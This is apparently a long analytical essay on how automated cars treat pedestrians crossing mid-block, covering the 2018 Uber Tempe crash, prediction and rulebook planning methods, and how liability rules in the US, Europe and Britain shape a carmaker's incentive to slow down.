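The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators weakly, and failing to guard against the inattention that automation tends to produce. It listed as further factors Arizona's lax supervision of testing and the crossing by Herzberg, whose blood contained a high level of methamphetamine. Arizona's rules on crossing and yielding match the model code, and the agency concluded that Herzberg had broken them.

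Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with her family. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the question of charges to another county's attorney, Polk (2019), who wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

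Tempe replaced the brick path with rocks that are hard to walk on and added more signs against crossing. All the changes the NTSB lists discourage walking there, and none slows the traffic.

### How much the missing goal explains

The NTSB gives two slightly different accounts of jaywalking's role in the crash. In describing the events, it says the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In its later analysis, it identifies three separate faults. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, and could not assign any pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block.

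The later analysis is more convincing, since the software assigned a goal only after it had assigned a class. Adding mid-block crossing as a possible goal would therefore not have been enough to save her, because the software would have assigned it only to someone already classed as a pedestrian.

A correct forecast would have helped a great deal if it had come in time. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 miles per hour. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was that distance from Herzberg about 2.2 seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the sensors first detected her.

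Even 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could have slowed much more than it did. Police tests found that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If it had braked at full strength after a quarter-second delay for the brakes to act, it would have hit her at about 17 miles per hour instead of 39, and she would have had a much better chance of surviving.

The NTSB's report includes evidence on three other changes.

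| What if | Result |
|---|---|
| The operator had been watching the road | She would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe |
| Volvo's emergency braking had been on | In Volvo's simulation, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other 3 |
| The car had been running Uber's software of September 2018 | In Uber's simulation, the car braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact and did not hit her |

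Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the British research centre Thatcham staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that a standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably. Uber's simulation cannot isolate the effect of the missing goal, because by then Uber had also changed how the software tracked objects and braked.

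Several safeguards failed, and any one of a few would probably have saved her even with the faulty forecast. The missing goal reveals more about what Uber expected of its software. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks, but left mid-block crossing out of the goals in the software they supervised.

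When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, though Arizona's rules still required that pedestrian to yield. This suggests that a company can fairly easily remove a legal category built into its prediction software this way once it decides to, without any change in the law.

### People whom the classes fit badly

Herzberg was on foot, so the NTSB applied Arizona's rules for pedestrians to her. The path the software predicted for her depended on whether it classified her as a person or a bicycle. Cyclists in a traffic lane normally ride along it, so when the software classified her as a bicycle 2.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would move along the lane beside the car, though she was walking across it.

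Each class therefore carried an assumption about where its members belong on the road. The assumption works for most people most of the time, but it is likely to work less well for someone pushing a pram or a shopping cart, using a wheelchair in the roadway, or walking a bicycle. More classes would help only if the software recognised them reliably. Uber's other remedy was to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. Several seconds of sideways movement are good evidence that an object is crossing the road, whatever its class.

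### Forecasts that assume obedience

Uber's omission was an extreme case of a common simplification. In *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) survey ways of building traffic law into driving software. They find that prediction methods usually assume other road users will obey the law. This assumption leaves the planner fewer movements to consider. At a sign forbidding U-turns, for example, a predictor that takes the sign into account would assign almost no probability to another car making one.

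Assuming that people obey the law is safe for red lights, where nearly every driver stops, but much less so for crossing rules that most people break. In New York, where almost everybody jaywalks, a forecast based on the old ban would have been constantly wrong. The prediction module needs an estimate of how often people step out at a given place, and the law is only a rough guide to that.

Some researchers have tried to predict violations directly. Manas and colleagues describe a method by Gressenbuch and Althoff, who wrote traffic rules as formulas that measure how close a driver is to breaking them. They trained a neural network on those measurements to recognise drivers who were about to break a rule. On highway data, this improved predictions of illegal lane changes.

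The same approach would be awkward for pedestrians. On a block without signals at both ends, the model code lets people cross mid-block if they yield, so a detector of illegal crossings might not flag a person who is about to cross lawfully but has misjudged the car's speed. The car needs to slow for her either way, so it is more useful to predict where she will walk than whether she will break the law.

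### Rulebooks

A planner also needs a way to resolve conflicts between its aims. One method is a rulebook, which ranks the car's rules by importance. Manas and colleagues describe the original proposal as ranking ethical rules, such as not harming pedestrians, above traffic law, and traffic law above local etiquette. That ordering resembles the model code, in which due care overrides right of way.

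Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly the car breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. The designer can rank one rule above another, rank them equally, or leave them unranked. One course of action is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks a higher-ranking rule less badly. A slight risk of hitting someone therefore outweighs any amount of delay, unless the designer has set a level of risk below which the rule counts as satisfied.

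The original method can judge a drive only afterwards, when everyone's movements are known. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends it to choices the car must make before those movements are known. The paper's example resembles that of the woman at the kerb. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour), and 25 metres ahead some pedestrians are walking on the sidewalk, with no crosswalk.

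The example has four possibilities. There is a 98% chance that everybody stays on the sidewalk whatever the car does, and a 0.1% chance that somebody enters the road whatever the car does, for instance by tripping. There is a 0.9% chance that somebody will cross if the car slows at all, because they think it is yielding, and a 1% chance that somebody will cross only if the car brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared.

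The rulebook ranks avoiding pedestrians highest and measures a violation by the square of the car's speed at impact. Keeping to the lane comes next. Helping traffic to flow and keeping passengers comfortable come below that, and neither is ranked above the other.

| What the car does | Chance of hitting someone | Speed at impact | Average violation of the top rule | Lesser rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
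| Keeps its speed | 0.1% | 15 m/s | 0.225 | None |
| Slows gently, at 1 m/s² | 1% | 13.2 m/s | 1.75 | Traffic flow |
| Brakes to a stop, at 4.5 m/s² | 0 | – | 0 | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Keeps its speed and moves over by 1 metre | 0 | – | 0 | Lane keeping |

The best choice depends on how the designer measures risk and how much risk is acceptable. If a 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable, the car should keep its speed, because that breaks no other rule. If that chance is too high, the car should stop or move over, depending on how strictly it must keep to its lane. Slowing gently is best if, for example, the designer considers only the worst possible outcome and tolerates an impact at 13.2 metres per second but not at 15.

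At a tolerance of 0.1%, a car that passed 1,000 such groups would hit one person on average. The probabilities are illustrative, and no maker could accept a figure like that for an ordinary sidewalk.

On the average measure, gentle slowing, which most people would call the careful choice, is almost eight times as bad as keeping speed. This follows from the assumed 0.9% chance that somebody misreads the car. If that chance were below about 0.03%, slowing would be better. The example also fixes the car's whole path in advance, so the car keeps slowing gently even after someone has stepped in front of it, when a real planner would brake harder. The example is therefore a good reason to make a car's intentions clear, but it only weakly supports driving past people at full speed.

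Priority affects the example, though none of its four rules covers it. A pedestrian who takes slowing as an invitation to cross has misread the car only because the car has priority there. If pedestrians had priority mid-block, she would be right, and the rulebook would need a rule requiring the car to let her cross. Far more than 2% of people might then step out, so the probabilities would have to change too.

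Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write the rulebook and designers could add the measures of risk. A city could then see where yielding to pedestrians ranked and ask for a change. But to know how the car would behave, the city would also need the risk tolerance and the estimates of what pedestrians do, since these can reverse the result even when the ranking stays the same.

### A price on entering an intersection

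Other planners turn right of way into a number and add it to the car's other penalties. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of this kind. A neural network proposes a path, and a second component adds up the risk along it from nearby objects, lane markings and intersections. If the total exceeds 0.7 at any point, a more cautious planner takes over and looks for a less risky path.

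The risk value of an intersection is 0 if the car has right of way and 4 if it does not. The car has right of way by default, except when the light is red, when traffic comes from the right at an intersection without signals, or when an emergency vehicle approaches. None of the listed right-of-way rules mentions pedestrians.

Pedestrians have their own risk values, which depend on their position relative to the car and how soon it could reach them.

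| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Pedestrian | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The risk is highest at the pedestrian's position and falls with distance. It spreads further around a pedestrian than it would around a car of the same size, and it is the same whether or not the pedestrian is at a crosswalk. For someone half a metre wide standing 2 metres to the side of the car's path, the paper's formula gives a risk of more than 2.5 at the medium level, well above the threshold of 0.7. The cautious planner would therefore take over for the woman at the kerb, even though the car has priority.

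This is a counterexample to the second premise. The system encodes right of way, but it treats the danger to a pedestrian separately from who should yield, much as the model code separates due care from priority. The system may be too cautious for real streets. On a busy shopping street, people stand within a few metres of the car's path almost continuously, so the car would use the cautious planner most of the time.

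Janssen and colleagues ran 160 simulations in which another vehicle drove through a red light, but they have not tested the system with pedestrians. The added component cut collisions with the other vehicle from 48 to 5. When that vehicle was an ordinary car, the system's car had right of way, so the intersection itself added no risk, but the danger from the other car was enough to make it stop. In 7 simulations, however, the system's caution led its car to swerve off the road and hit something such as a tree or a fence.

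### From statutes to requirements

Engineers who write such rules by hand must read the law, decide which parts apply where and update the rules when the law changes. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to automate much of this work for Chinese traffic law. They split four laws and a national standard into 310 provisions and labelled each with the conditions under which it applies, such as a type of road or a traffic light. For each situation a car meets, the method retrieves every provision whose conditions all hold. The language model then sorts these provisions into what the car must do and what it must not do.

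The researchers compared the output with requirements that people had written for 896 combinations of road conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in wording was 0.73 for things the car must do and 0.77 for things it must not do, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternative method. This is a large improvement, but the software still gets a good part of the requirements wrong, so it should not be the only basis for deciding when a car yields.

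A method like this takes its priority rules from statute. This can make change easier, because a city that gave pedestrians priority mid-block would only have to supply the new text. Jian and colleagues have already added requirements derived this way to maps covering more than 1,500 kilometres of road in areas of China and the United States where robotaxis operate.

The American rule on mid-block crossing places a duty on the pedestrian, so a method that collects the car's duties would take none from it. The method would include the driver's duty to "exercise due care", but that duty does not specify a speed. Someone would still have to decide how fast the car may pass a person at the kerb, and readers of the statute could not tell that anyone had made that decision.

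Engineers often settle vague terms by measuring what drivers do. One study in the survey by Manas and colleagues examined hundreds of lane changes to determine how far a car may drift sideways before it counts as interfering with others. This approach is sensible, since courts also judge reasonableness partly by common practice. But if engineers defined due care towards pedestrians the same way, the usual speed of drivers passing a kerb would become the standard of careful driving. On a street where drivers had never slowed for pedestrians, the standard would not require them to.

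Many automated driving systems don't follow the written law closely. Jian and colleagues monitored 20 systems from research institutions at a national competition in China, using real roads and virtual traffic. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, a group that included pedestrians at marked crosswalks, emergency vehicles and oncoming traffic. The figure combines all three groups, so it doesn't show how many systems failed to yield to pedestrians.

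Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems represent other road users mainly as physical objects, with no record of who has priority. This counts against the simple form of the second premise, since software with no priority rule has not taken one over. But even without such a rule, a car that keeps going unless something is in its way behaves as if it had priority everywhere, including at crosswalks, where the law gives priority to the pedestrian.

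### Habits learned from human drivers

Most driving models learn from data and contain no explicit statement of the law, according to Jian and colleagues. A model that imitates recorded drives picks up the drivers' habits, including unlawful ones, such as failing to yield at crosswalks, and generous ones, such as the Chapel Hill custom of stopping for pedestrians.

What a driving model copies from human drivers depends on how it is trained. Suppose that at one mid-block spot, 90% of drivers keep going at 30 miles per hour and 10% stop. A model that always picks the most common action will never stop there, so pedestrians lose the few stops they now get. A model that chooses each action as often as drivers do will stop one time in ten, and pedestrians at the kerb can't tell when it will. A model that averages the drivers' speeds will slow to 27 miles per hour. Hardly any driver does that,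 and a pedestrian might think the car is about to yield.

Recorded drives also lack evidence that a new rule would need. Pedestrians' behaviour depends partly on how cars behave, as in Wongpiromsarn's example. Where drivers seldom slow for people at the kerb, the recordings contain few examples of what people do when a car slows. A model trained on them can accurately predict that pedestrians will wait for a car that keeps going, but be badly wrong about what they will do when a car gives way.

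If the forecast leads the car to keep going, the pedestrian waits, and the company records another example of a pedestrian waiting. Data gathered this way can keep confirming the existing rule. Waymo's software increasingly learns from its own driving, but it could escape this pattern if the company also trained it in simulations where cars yield and pedestrians respond. The results would then depend on how realistic the simulated pedestrians were.

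It is also harder for a regulator to identify a habit that software learned from data than one that engineers programmed. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States to remove a setting that let its driver-assistance software roll slowly through some all-way stops, as many people do. Tesla's engineers had written that behaviour into the software, so they could disable it with an update. When a model has learned a habit from thousands of recorded drives, there may be no setting to disable, and engineers have to change the training examples, the rewards or the checks on the model's output.

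Testers can still find such a habit without reading the code by putting the same simulated pedestrian at the same kerb, once with a painted crosswalk and once without, and comparing the car's speed as it approaches. If the car slows only for the crosswalk, the software may be correctly predicting that people are more likely to step out there. To check, the testers can retrain the software in simulations where pedestrians step out equally often in both places. If the car still slows only at the crosswalk, the software is giving weight to the legal category beyond its use in predicting what pedestrians will do.

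## Who pays when a pedestrian is hit

A company whose cars slow only at painted crosswalks can retrain them to slow for people elsewhere, but slower trips cost it money. Its gain from retraining them depends partly on how much compensation it would otherwise have paid to people its cars hit. In most of the United States, that compensation shrinks as the pedestrian's share of the blame grows, and anyone who crosses mid-block in front of a car with the right of way starts with some of the blame.

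### From a crossing rule to a share of the blame

An injured pedestrian usually sues for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care and so causing harm. She must prove that the driver owed her a duty of care, breached it and injured her as a result. *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* (Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan, 2019) notes that the duty is rarely disputed in English law, because courts have long accepted that drivers owe one to other road users. The parties usually argue about whether the driver breached it.

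American judges sometimes explain why someone was negligent with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose slowing for a woman at the kerb costs everyone a total of 50 cents in lost time, and hitting her would cause a loss of $1,000,000. Under Hand's formula, a driver should slow if doing so cuts the chance of hitting her by more than one in two million.

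Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and they may not need to when someone has broken a traffic law. In many states, breaking a safety law without an excuse is itself negligence, called negligence per se, if the law exists to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of person. Other states presume negligence from the violation or treat it merely as evidence of negligence.

The doctrine applies to pedestrians as well as drivers, but it helps drivers more in a mid-block crash. The model code specifically requires a pedestrian to yield there, so the driver's lawyer can show that the pedestrian broke that rule. The driver's duty of due care only restates the general standard, so the pedestrian's lawyer still has to persuade the jury that a careful driver would have slowed down.

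New York City's 2025 reform took away part of this advantage. A defendant there can no longer easily argue that a pedestrian broke the law by failing to yield, but may still argue that she was careless to ignore drivers' right of way.

### One injury under five rules

Suppose the woman survives with losses of $1,000,000, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to her and 40% to the company that runs the car. The damages she can recover depend on where she was crossing.

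| Rule | Where it applies | What she recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative negligence | California, and New York until May 2026 | $400,000 |
| Comparative negligence with a 50% or 51% bar | Texas, and New York since May 2026 | Nothing |
| Contributory negligence | Maryland | Nothing |
| Article 185 | The Netherlands | At least $500,000 |
| Law of July 5, 1985 | France | $1,000,000 |

Comparative negligence reduces an injured person's damages by her share of the fault. The pure form has no cut-off. Levasseur and DeMicco, in *NYS Civil Procedure Insight*, give the example of a plaintiff who was 99% responsible for an accident and could still recover 1% of the damages.

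Most states that compare fault also bar recovery when the injured person's share is too high. Under Texas's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, a person whose responsibility is "greater than 50 percent" recovers nothing, and the jury must give its percentages in whole numbers. Lawyers call this a 51% bar. *The Extrapolation of Defendants' Liabilities Under CPLR Article 16*, a law review article that predates New York's change, counts 21 states with this kind of bar and describes another group that bars recovery at 50% or more. The two rules differ only when the jury splits the blame evenly, in which case a pedestrian with $1 million in damages gets $500,000 under the 51% bar and nothing under the 50% bar.

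On May 27, 2026, New York adopted a rule that blocks an injury claim from a car crash if the injured person's share of the fault is greater than the defendants' combined share (Public.Law, *N.Y. Civil Practice Law & Rules Section 1411*). The rule makes no exception for pedestrians, although a spokesperson for Governor Kathy Hochul had promised "full protections for pedestrians and cyclists" in Streetsblog's *How Do You Do That to People* (2026). The woman could still claim the state's no-fault insurance benefits, normally up to $50,000. The rule does not apply to claims over deaths, as Levasseur and DeMicco point out, so if the crash had killed her, her family could still recover 40% of their loss.

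Police in New York City can no longer fine a pedestrian for crossing mid-block. But if she is hit and a jury finds her 60% at fault for $1 million in damages, she now loses the $400,000 she would have recovered a year earlier.

Hochul presented the change as a way to make car insurance cheaper. Uber spent nearly $9.6 million advertising her proposals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tort Damage Caps, Tax Break Spat Stall NY Budget* (2026). Streetsblog, which campaigns for safer streets and opposed the law, describes the spending in *Hochul Signs Insurance Bill That Guts Crash Victims' Rights* (2026) as part of Uber's national effort to lower its liability, which now comes largely from its human drivers. If New York admits driverless taxis, the same bar will protect the companies that run them.

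Contributory negligence is harsher still, because an injured person who was even 1% at fault loses her whole claim if that fault helped cause the crash. Maryland has followed this rule since 1847, and its highest court refused to replace it in *James K. Coleman v. Soccer Association of Columbia* (Judge Eldridge, 2013). In a more recent appeal from the Maryland Courts, a jury had found both an unknown motorist and the injured man negligent, so the man lost his claim against his own insurer for what the motorist would have owed.

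Such a claim can still succeed under an old exception, the last clear chance doctrine, if the driver had a later opportunity to avoid the crash and carelessly missed it. An automated car's data could make that much easier to prove.

Washington, D.C., has kept the last clear chance doctrine but dropped contributory negligence for pedestrians. Under the D.C. Council's *Contributory negligence limitation*, a pedestrian's negligence bars recovery only if it is greater than that of all the defendants combined. A pedestrian who was 60% at fault would recover nothing, but one who was 50% at fault might recover full damages, because the section doesn't provide for reducing them.

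### The Dutch and French rules

Dutch law bases motorists' liability on the danger that cars pose to people outside them. Article 185 of the Road Traffic Act, as restated in a parliamentary paper from Officiële Bekendmakingen, requires the owner or keeper of a motor vehicle to pay for the harm it does to people it isn't carrying. The owner or keeper is exempt if the crash was due to force majeure, meaning circumstances for which the motorist bears no blame.

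*Spoorboekje Artikel 185 WVW* (2013), a guide from the Dutch insurers' association (Verbond van Verzekeraars), sets out how to work through a claim. The motorist can try to prove force majeure, but a pedestrian's mistake supports this defence only if it was so unlikely that the driver could reasonably ignore the possibility. If the defence fails, the damage is first split according to how much each side's mistakes contributed to the danger. The split is then adjusted for fairness, based on the car's mass and speed, the seriousness of the mistakes and the severity of the injury. If the injured person is 14 or older, the motorist's share is at least 50% unless that person acted intentionally or with recklessness bordering on intent.

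The woman's 40% therefore becomes at least 50%. A child under 14 would recover everything, with the same exception. According to SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, drivers must by law always allow for unpredictable behaviour by children, and even with adults a force majeure defence succeeds only in exceptional cases.

In an exceptional 1996 case, the Dutch Supreme Court accepted that a bus driver didn't have to expect an adult cyclist to cross on a red light from behind a stationary bus. The driver had entered the junction at 35 kilometres per hour and hit the cyclist. A motorist would find it harder to avoid liability for hitting a woman who had been standing in plain view at the kerb. A defect in the vehicle doesn't count as force majeure, so the owner of an automated car couldn't escape liability by showing that its sensors had failed.

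The 50% minimum protects the pedestrian but not the insurers who pay her bills. A health insurer that covers her treatment and then claims the money back recovers only the share set by the causal split, with a limited correction. If such an insurer covered $400,000 of her loss, the motorist's side might pay 40% of that and 50% of the other $600,000, a total of $460,000.

French law goes further. Under the *Loi du 5 juillet 1985* (1985), a pedestrian's fault doesn't reduce her compensation for injury unless it was "inexcusable" and the only cause of the accident. People under 16, over 70 or with a severe disability lose their compensation only if they deliberately sought to be hurt. An injured driver's own fault still reduces what the driver recovers. Brochu (2026) notes that most of the law's articles haven't changed in forty years.

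The outcome depends on what counts as inexcusable fault. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (1996), has defined it narrowly, as a deliberate fault of exceptional gravity that exposes someone, without good reason, to a danger the person should have recognised. In that case, a car hit a couple who were crossing a busy four-lane national road at dusk in the rain, with a crosswalk close by. The appeal court called their fault inexcusable and denied them compensation, but the Cour de cassation overturned its judgment. In another case, reproduced by Dalloz, it also found no inexcusable fault in a man who ran across the road without any precaution. Given these rulings, a company would be unlikely to prove inexcusable fault against a woman who misjudged a gap in traffic.

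### When the driver is a product

Software controls how an automated car drives, so an injured pedestrian may have another kind of claim, product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause. A badly wired sensor in a single car is a manufacturing defect. If the software is designed so that every car in the fleet passes people at the kerb at full speed, the pedestrian has to allege a design defect.

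American courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Some ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost, and this test is probably more important for software.

In the woman's case, the alternative design would be the same car with software that slows for people at the kerb. The third premise of the argument against drivers' priority depends on comparing the two designs, which hardly anyone outside the companies can do. In a design-defect trial, a court could force a maker to hand over its simulations and driving data, which might show the drawbacks of slowing and how many people it would save.

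Such a trial would also be very expensive because both sides would need experts to examine the software, so few lawyers would take a case over an injury like a broken wrist. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated car safety, expects product liability to keep its usual role. But he doesn't want it to be the only remedy for everyday crashes, which he thinks suit negligence law better.

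The pedestrian's fault still counts if she claims the software was defective. A Texas jury assigns percentages of fault in the same way for carelessness and for an "unreasonably dangerous product", so at 60% the woman recovers nothing under either claim. New York law is less clear. Its new bar on recovery covers injury claims under the part of the insurance law that deals with negligence in using or operating a vehicle. A design claim against a separate manufacturer may fall outside that bar, and she would then still recover $400,000.

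### What a maker saves by slowing down

Suppose slowing for people at the kerb costs a maker $6 per trip and prevents $10 of expected harm to pedestrians. These figures are far too high for a real trip, but they keep the arithmetic simple. Slowing has a net benefit of $4. But a maker that pays for only 40% of the harm saves just $4 in damages by slowing, which leaves it $2 worse off.

More generally, a maker that pays a share s of the harm gains from a precaution only if

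s × harm prevented > cost

If the maker pays 40% of the damages, a $6 precaution has to prevent more than $15 of harm to pay for itself. Under contributory negligence or a 50% bar, slowing for pedestrians like the woman saves the maker nothing. It saves the full $10 in France and $5 under the Dutch minimum of 50%, which is $1 less than the precaution costs. Children under 14 recover full damages in the Netherlands, so slowing would pay for itself there if more than a fifth of the harm it prevented would have fallen on them.

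This calculation assumes that the maker pays the same share whether or not its cars slow down. But in a negligence case, slowing can change the verdict. Suppose the expected harm is $30 per trip if the car keeps its speed and $20 if it slows, and the woman's share of the fault is again 60% under pure comparative negligence.

| How courts treat the maker | Damages if the car keeps its speed | Damages if it slows | Saving |
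|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent only if the car keeps its speed | $12 | $0 | $12 |
| Liable either way | $12 | $8 | $4 |
| Not negligent either way | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If courts treat failing to slow down as careless, the maker spends $6 to save $12, and comparative negligence works well even though the pedestrian bears part of the loss. If they treat it as normal driving, the maker has no financial reason to slow the car, however small the pedestrian's share of the blame. The standard of care can therefore matter more than how blame is divided. Courts that judge reasonable speed by what human drivers usually do will not reward makers whose cars drive more carefully than that.

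The two sides can also dispute the percentages. In New York, a jury that puts the pedestrian's share of the fault at 51% instead of 50% now saves the defendant $500,000 on a loss of $1,000,000. One injured man told Streetsblog that the other side had claimed, including in legal filings, that he ran across mid-block against a red light. An automated car's recordings could quickly settle a dispute like that, but the company holds them, and a pedestrian may have to sue to see them.

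Damages are only part of what a crash costs. A state can suspend a company's permit, and federal regulators can seek a recall over an unreasonable risk, regardless of who was to blame for the crash. If 1,000 robotaxis each earn $200 a day, a 30-day suspension costs the company $6 million in revenue, six times the woman's entire loss. For a large fleet, the threat of suspension may well influence the software more than any liability rule does.

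These pressures are weaker when people think the pedestrian should have waited. After the Tempe crash, for which prosecutors did not charge Uber, some in the industry asked pedestrians to behave better. Streetsblog's *Self-Driving Car Makers Prepare to Blame "Jaywalkers"* repeats advice that Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and investor in driverless start-ups, gave Bloomberg: "Please be lawful and please be considerate." A company whose customers agree with him loses less of its reputation when one of its cars hits someone mid-block. The risks of losing reputation and paying damages can therefore fail to deter companies in the same cases.

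There is also a case for keeping the pedestrian's fault as a defence, because pedestrians can prevent crashes too, and some might take less care if they recovered in full whatever they did. But anyone who steps out carelessly is already risking her life, which money can't replace, and few people know whether their state has a 51% bar. A rule on damages is more likely to influence the engineers who decide how fast a car passes her, because they have months to think about it and lawyers to advise them. The concern is stronger with people who stage crashes for money. The French and Dutch laws deal with this by excluding people who mean to be hurt, which doesn't require cutting everyone else's damages.

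### Laws for automated cars

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove that anyone was negligent, but the insurer could reduce her damages if she was partly at fault. In *Eagle v Chambers* (2003), a trial judge put 60% of the blame on a teenager who was walking in the road, and the Court of Appeal cut her share to 40%. It held that a pedestrian will rarely be more to blame than a driver unless she suddenly moves into the car's path, partly because a car can do so much more damage.

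A separate law governs which automated cars may drive on British roads. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles that will make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a page on government research, calls this standard the legal benchmark for judging human drivers. It is higher than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

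*Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out the government's draft principles for consultation. Some respondents wanted cars to be safer than a careful and competent human. The government decided against this standard because nobody had defined it and it might delay cars that would improve road safety. The consultation ran until September 9, 2026, and the final version is due to go to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

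Several of the ten draft principles affect the woman at the kerb. Cars should detect and predict hazards "proactively", which gives a regulator grounds to object if they ignore someone who may step out. They should also follow the Highway Code as well as traffic law, so the Code's advice to give way to people waiting to cross at a junction could matter more for software than for a human driver. Makers who compare their cars with human drivers, or use data from human drivers, should choose sober, attentive drivers who follow the rules. That would make it harder to defend a bad habit by arguing that most drivers share it.

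Another draft principle is that cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is the closest any of these laws comes to banning a shift in risk, but measuring an increase requires a baseline. The 2024 Act uses what British roads would be like without automated cars. If the cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, they meet this standard, even if the same cars would injure fewer still under a different rule of priority. The principles cover authorisation and don't mention damages, so the pedestrian's fault remains a partial defence under the 2018 Act.

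In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries caused by its operation, without proof of negligence, unless the cause was force majeure. The keeper is normally the person or company that pays to run the vehicle. For automated driving, the legislature raised the limit on this liability for deaths and injuries from €5 million to €10 million per crash, but it kept the rule that reduces compensation when the injured person is partly at fault. If the woman was 60% at fault, she would normally get 40% of her loss. German courts sometimes award nothing to an adult pedestrian who was grossly careless. Children under ten are not held responsible for careless mistakes in traffic, so their compensation is not reduced.

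The European Union has also revised its Product Liability Directive, which member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt and which covers products that go on sale after that date. The directive treats software as a product, lets courts order makers to disclose evidence, and allows a court to presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. These rules would help the woman show that the car should have slowed. But courts can still reduce or refuse damages under the directive when the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm.

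American measures have mostly left the rules on damages unchanged. California's police can now issue notices of noncompliance to manufacturers, which might help an injured pedestrian prove that the car was at fault. But a car that passed the woman within the speed limit may have broken no specific rule. The state still applies pure comparative negligence, so her share of the fault would reduce her damages by $600,000.

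Texas traffic law treats the owner of the driving system as the car's operator. A law the state passed in 2025 has required driverless commercial services to hold state authorisation since May 2026. The state's 51% bar, which denies damages to a pedestrian who is more than half at fault, still applies. The main federal bills of 2025 and 2026, including the SELF DRIVE Act in the House, mostly concern safety standards, exemptions from them and how far states may regulate the cars. State law still governs how a jury divides fault between a car and a pedestrian.

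Federal standards could still block some claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car was defective because it had no driver's airbag. Federal rules had deliberately let makers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a state court could not take that choice away. If a future standard let makers choose how their cars approach people at the kerb, makers could try the same defence against a pedestrian's design claim.

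### A computer driver, a safety test or strict liability

William Widen, a law professor, and Koopman want juries to judge the software as they would judge a person. Their paper *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* proposes a legal fiction called the "computer driver". It would be negligent whenever it took less care than "an attentive and unimpaired Human Driver in similar circumstances", and the manufacturer would be liable. An injured pedestrian could then win without an expert on neural networks. Their *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) argues that a statute should create this category partly to keep liability law with the states. The federal government regulates vehicle equipment, and it could otherwise gain control over driving software simply because the software has replaced the driver.

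The proposal would have helped in a crash like the one in Tempe, where an attentive human would probably have braked in time. It is less certain to help the woman at the kerb. If attentive drivers usually pass people there without slowing, a computer driver that does the same meets the standard.

It also keeps contributory and comparative negligence. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman want clear limits on findings of contributory negligence so that the defence doesn't become an "overbroad liability shield". They are concerned with people in the driver's seat, whom a maker might blame for failing to take over. A similar limit for pedestrians could stop a maker from using a pedestrian's failure to yield as a defence when the car had detected the person in time to stop.

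Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, would judge the safety of the whole fleet rather than the car's conduct in each encounter. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), he reasons that because one program drives every car of a given model, the maker can test its behaviour as a single design before sale. If testing shows the cars are at least twice as safe as conventional ones, and the maker warns buyers of the remaining risk, he would treat the design as reasonably safe. The maker would then not be liable for an ordinary crash, but would still be liable for one caused by a malfunction such as a software bug.

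His approach would give makers a clear target and could bring safer cars onto the road sooner. For pedestrians, though, it has two weaknesses: a warning to the buyer doesn't reach the person the car hits, and a car could be twice as safe overall while its treatment of people at the kerb remained worse than it needed to be. In a separate paper on how safe such cars should be, Koopman and Widen reject any single measure of net risk. They would require makers to lower total harm, limit the transfer of risk onto vulnerable people, and avoid negligent driving in particular cases.

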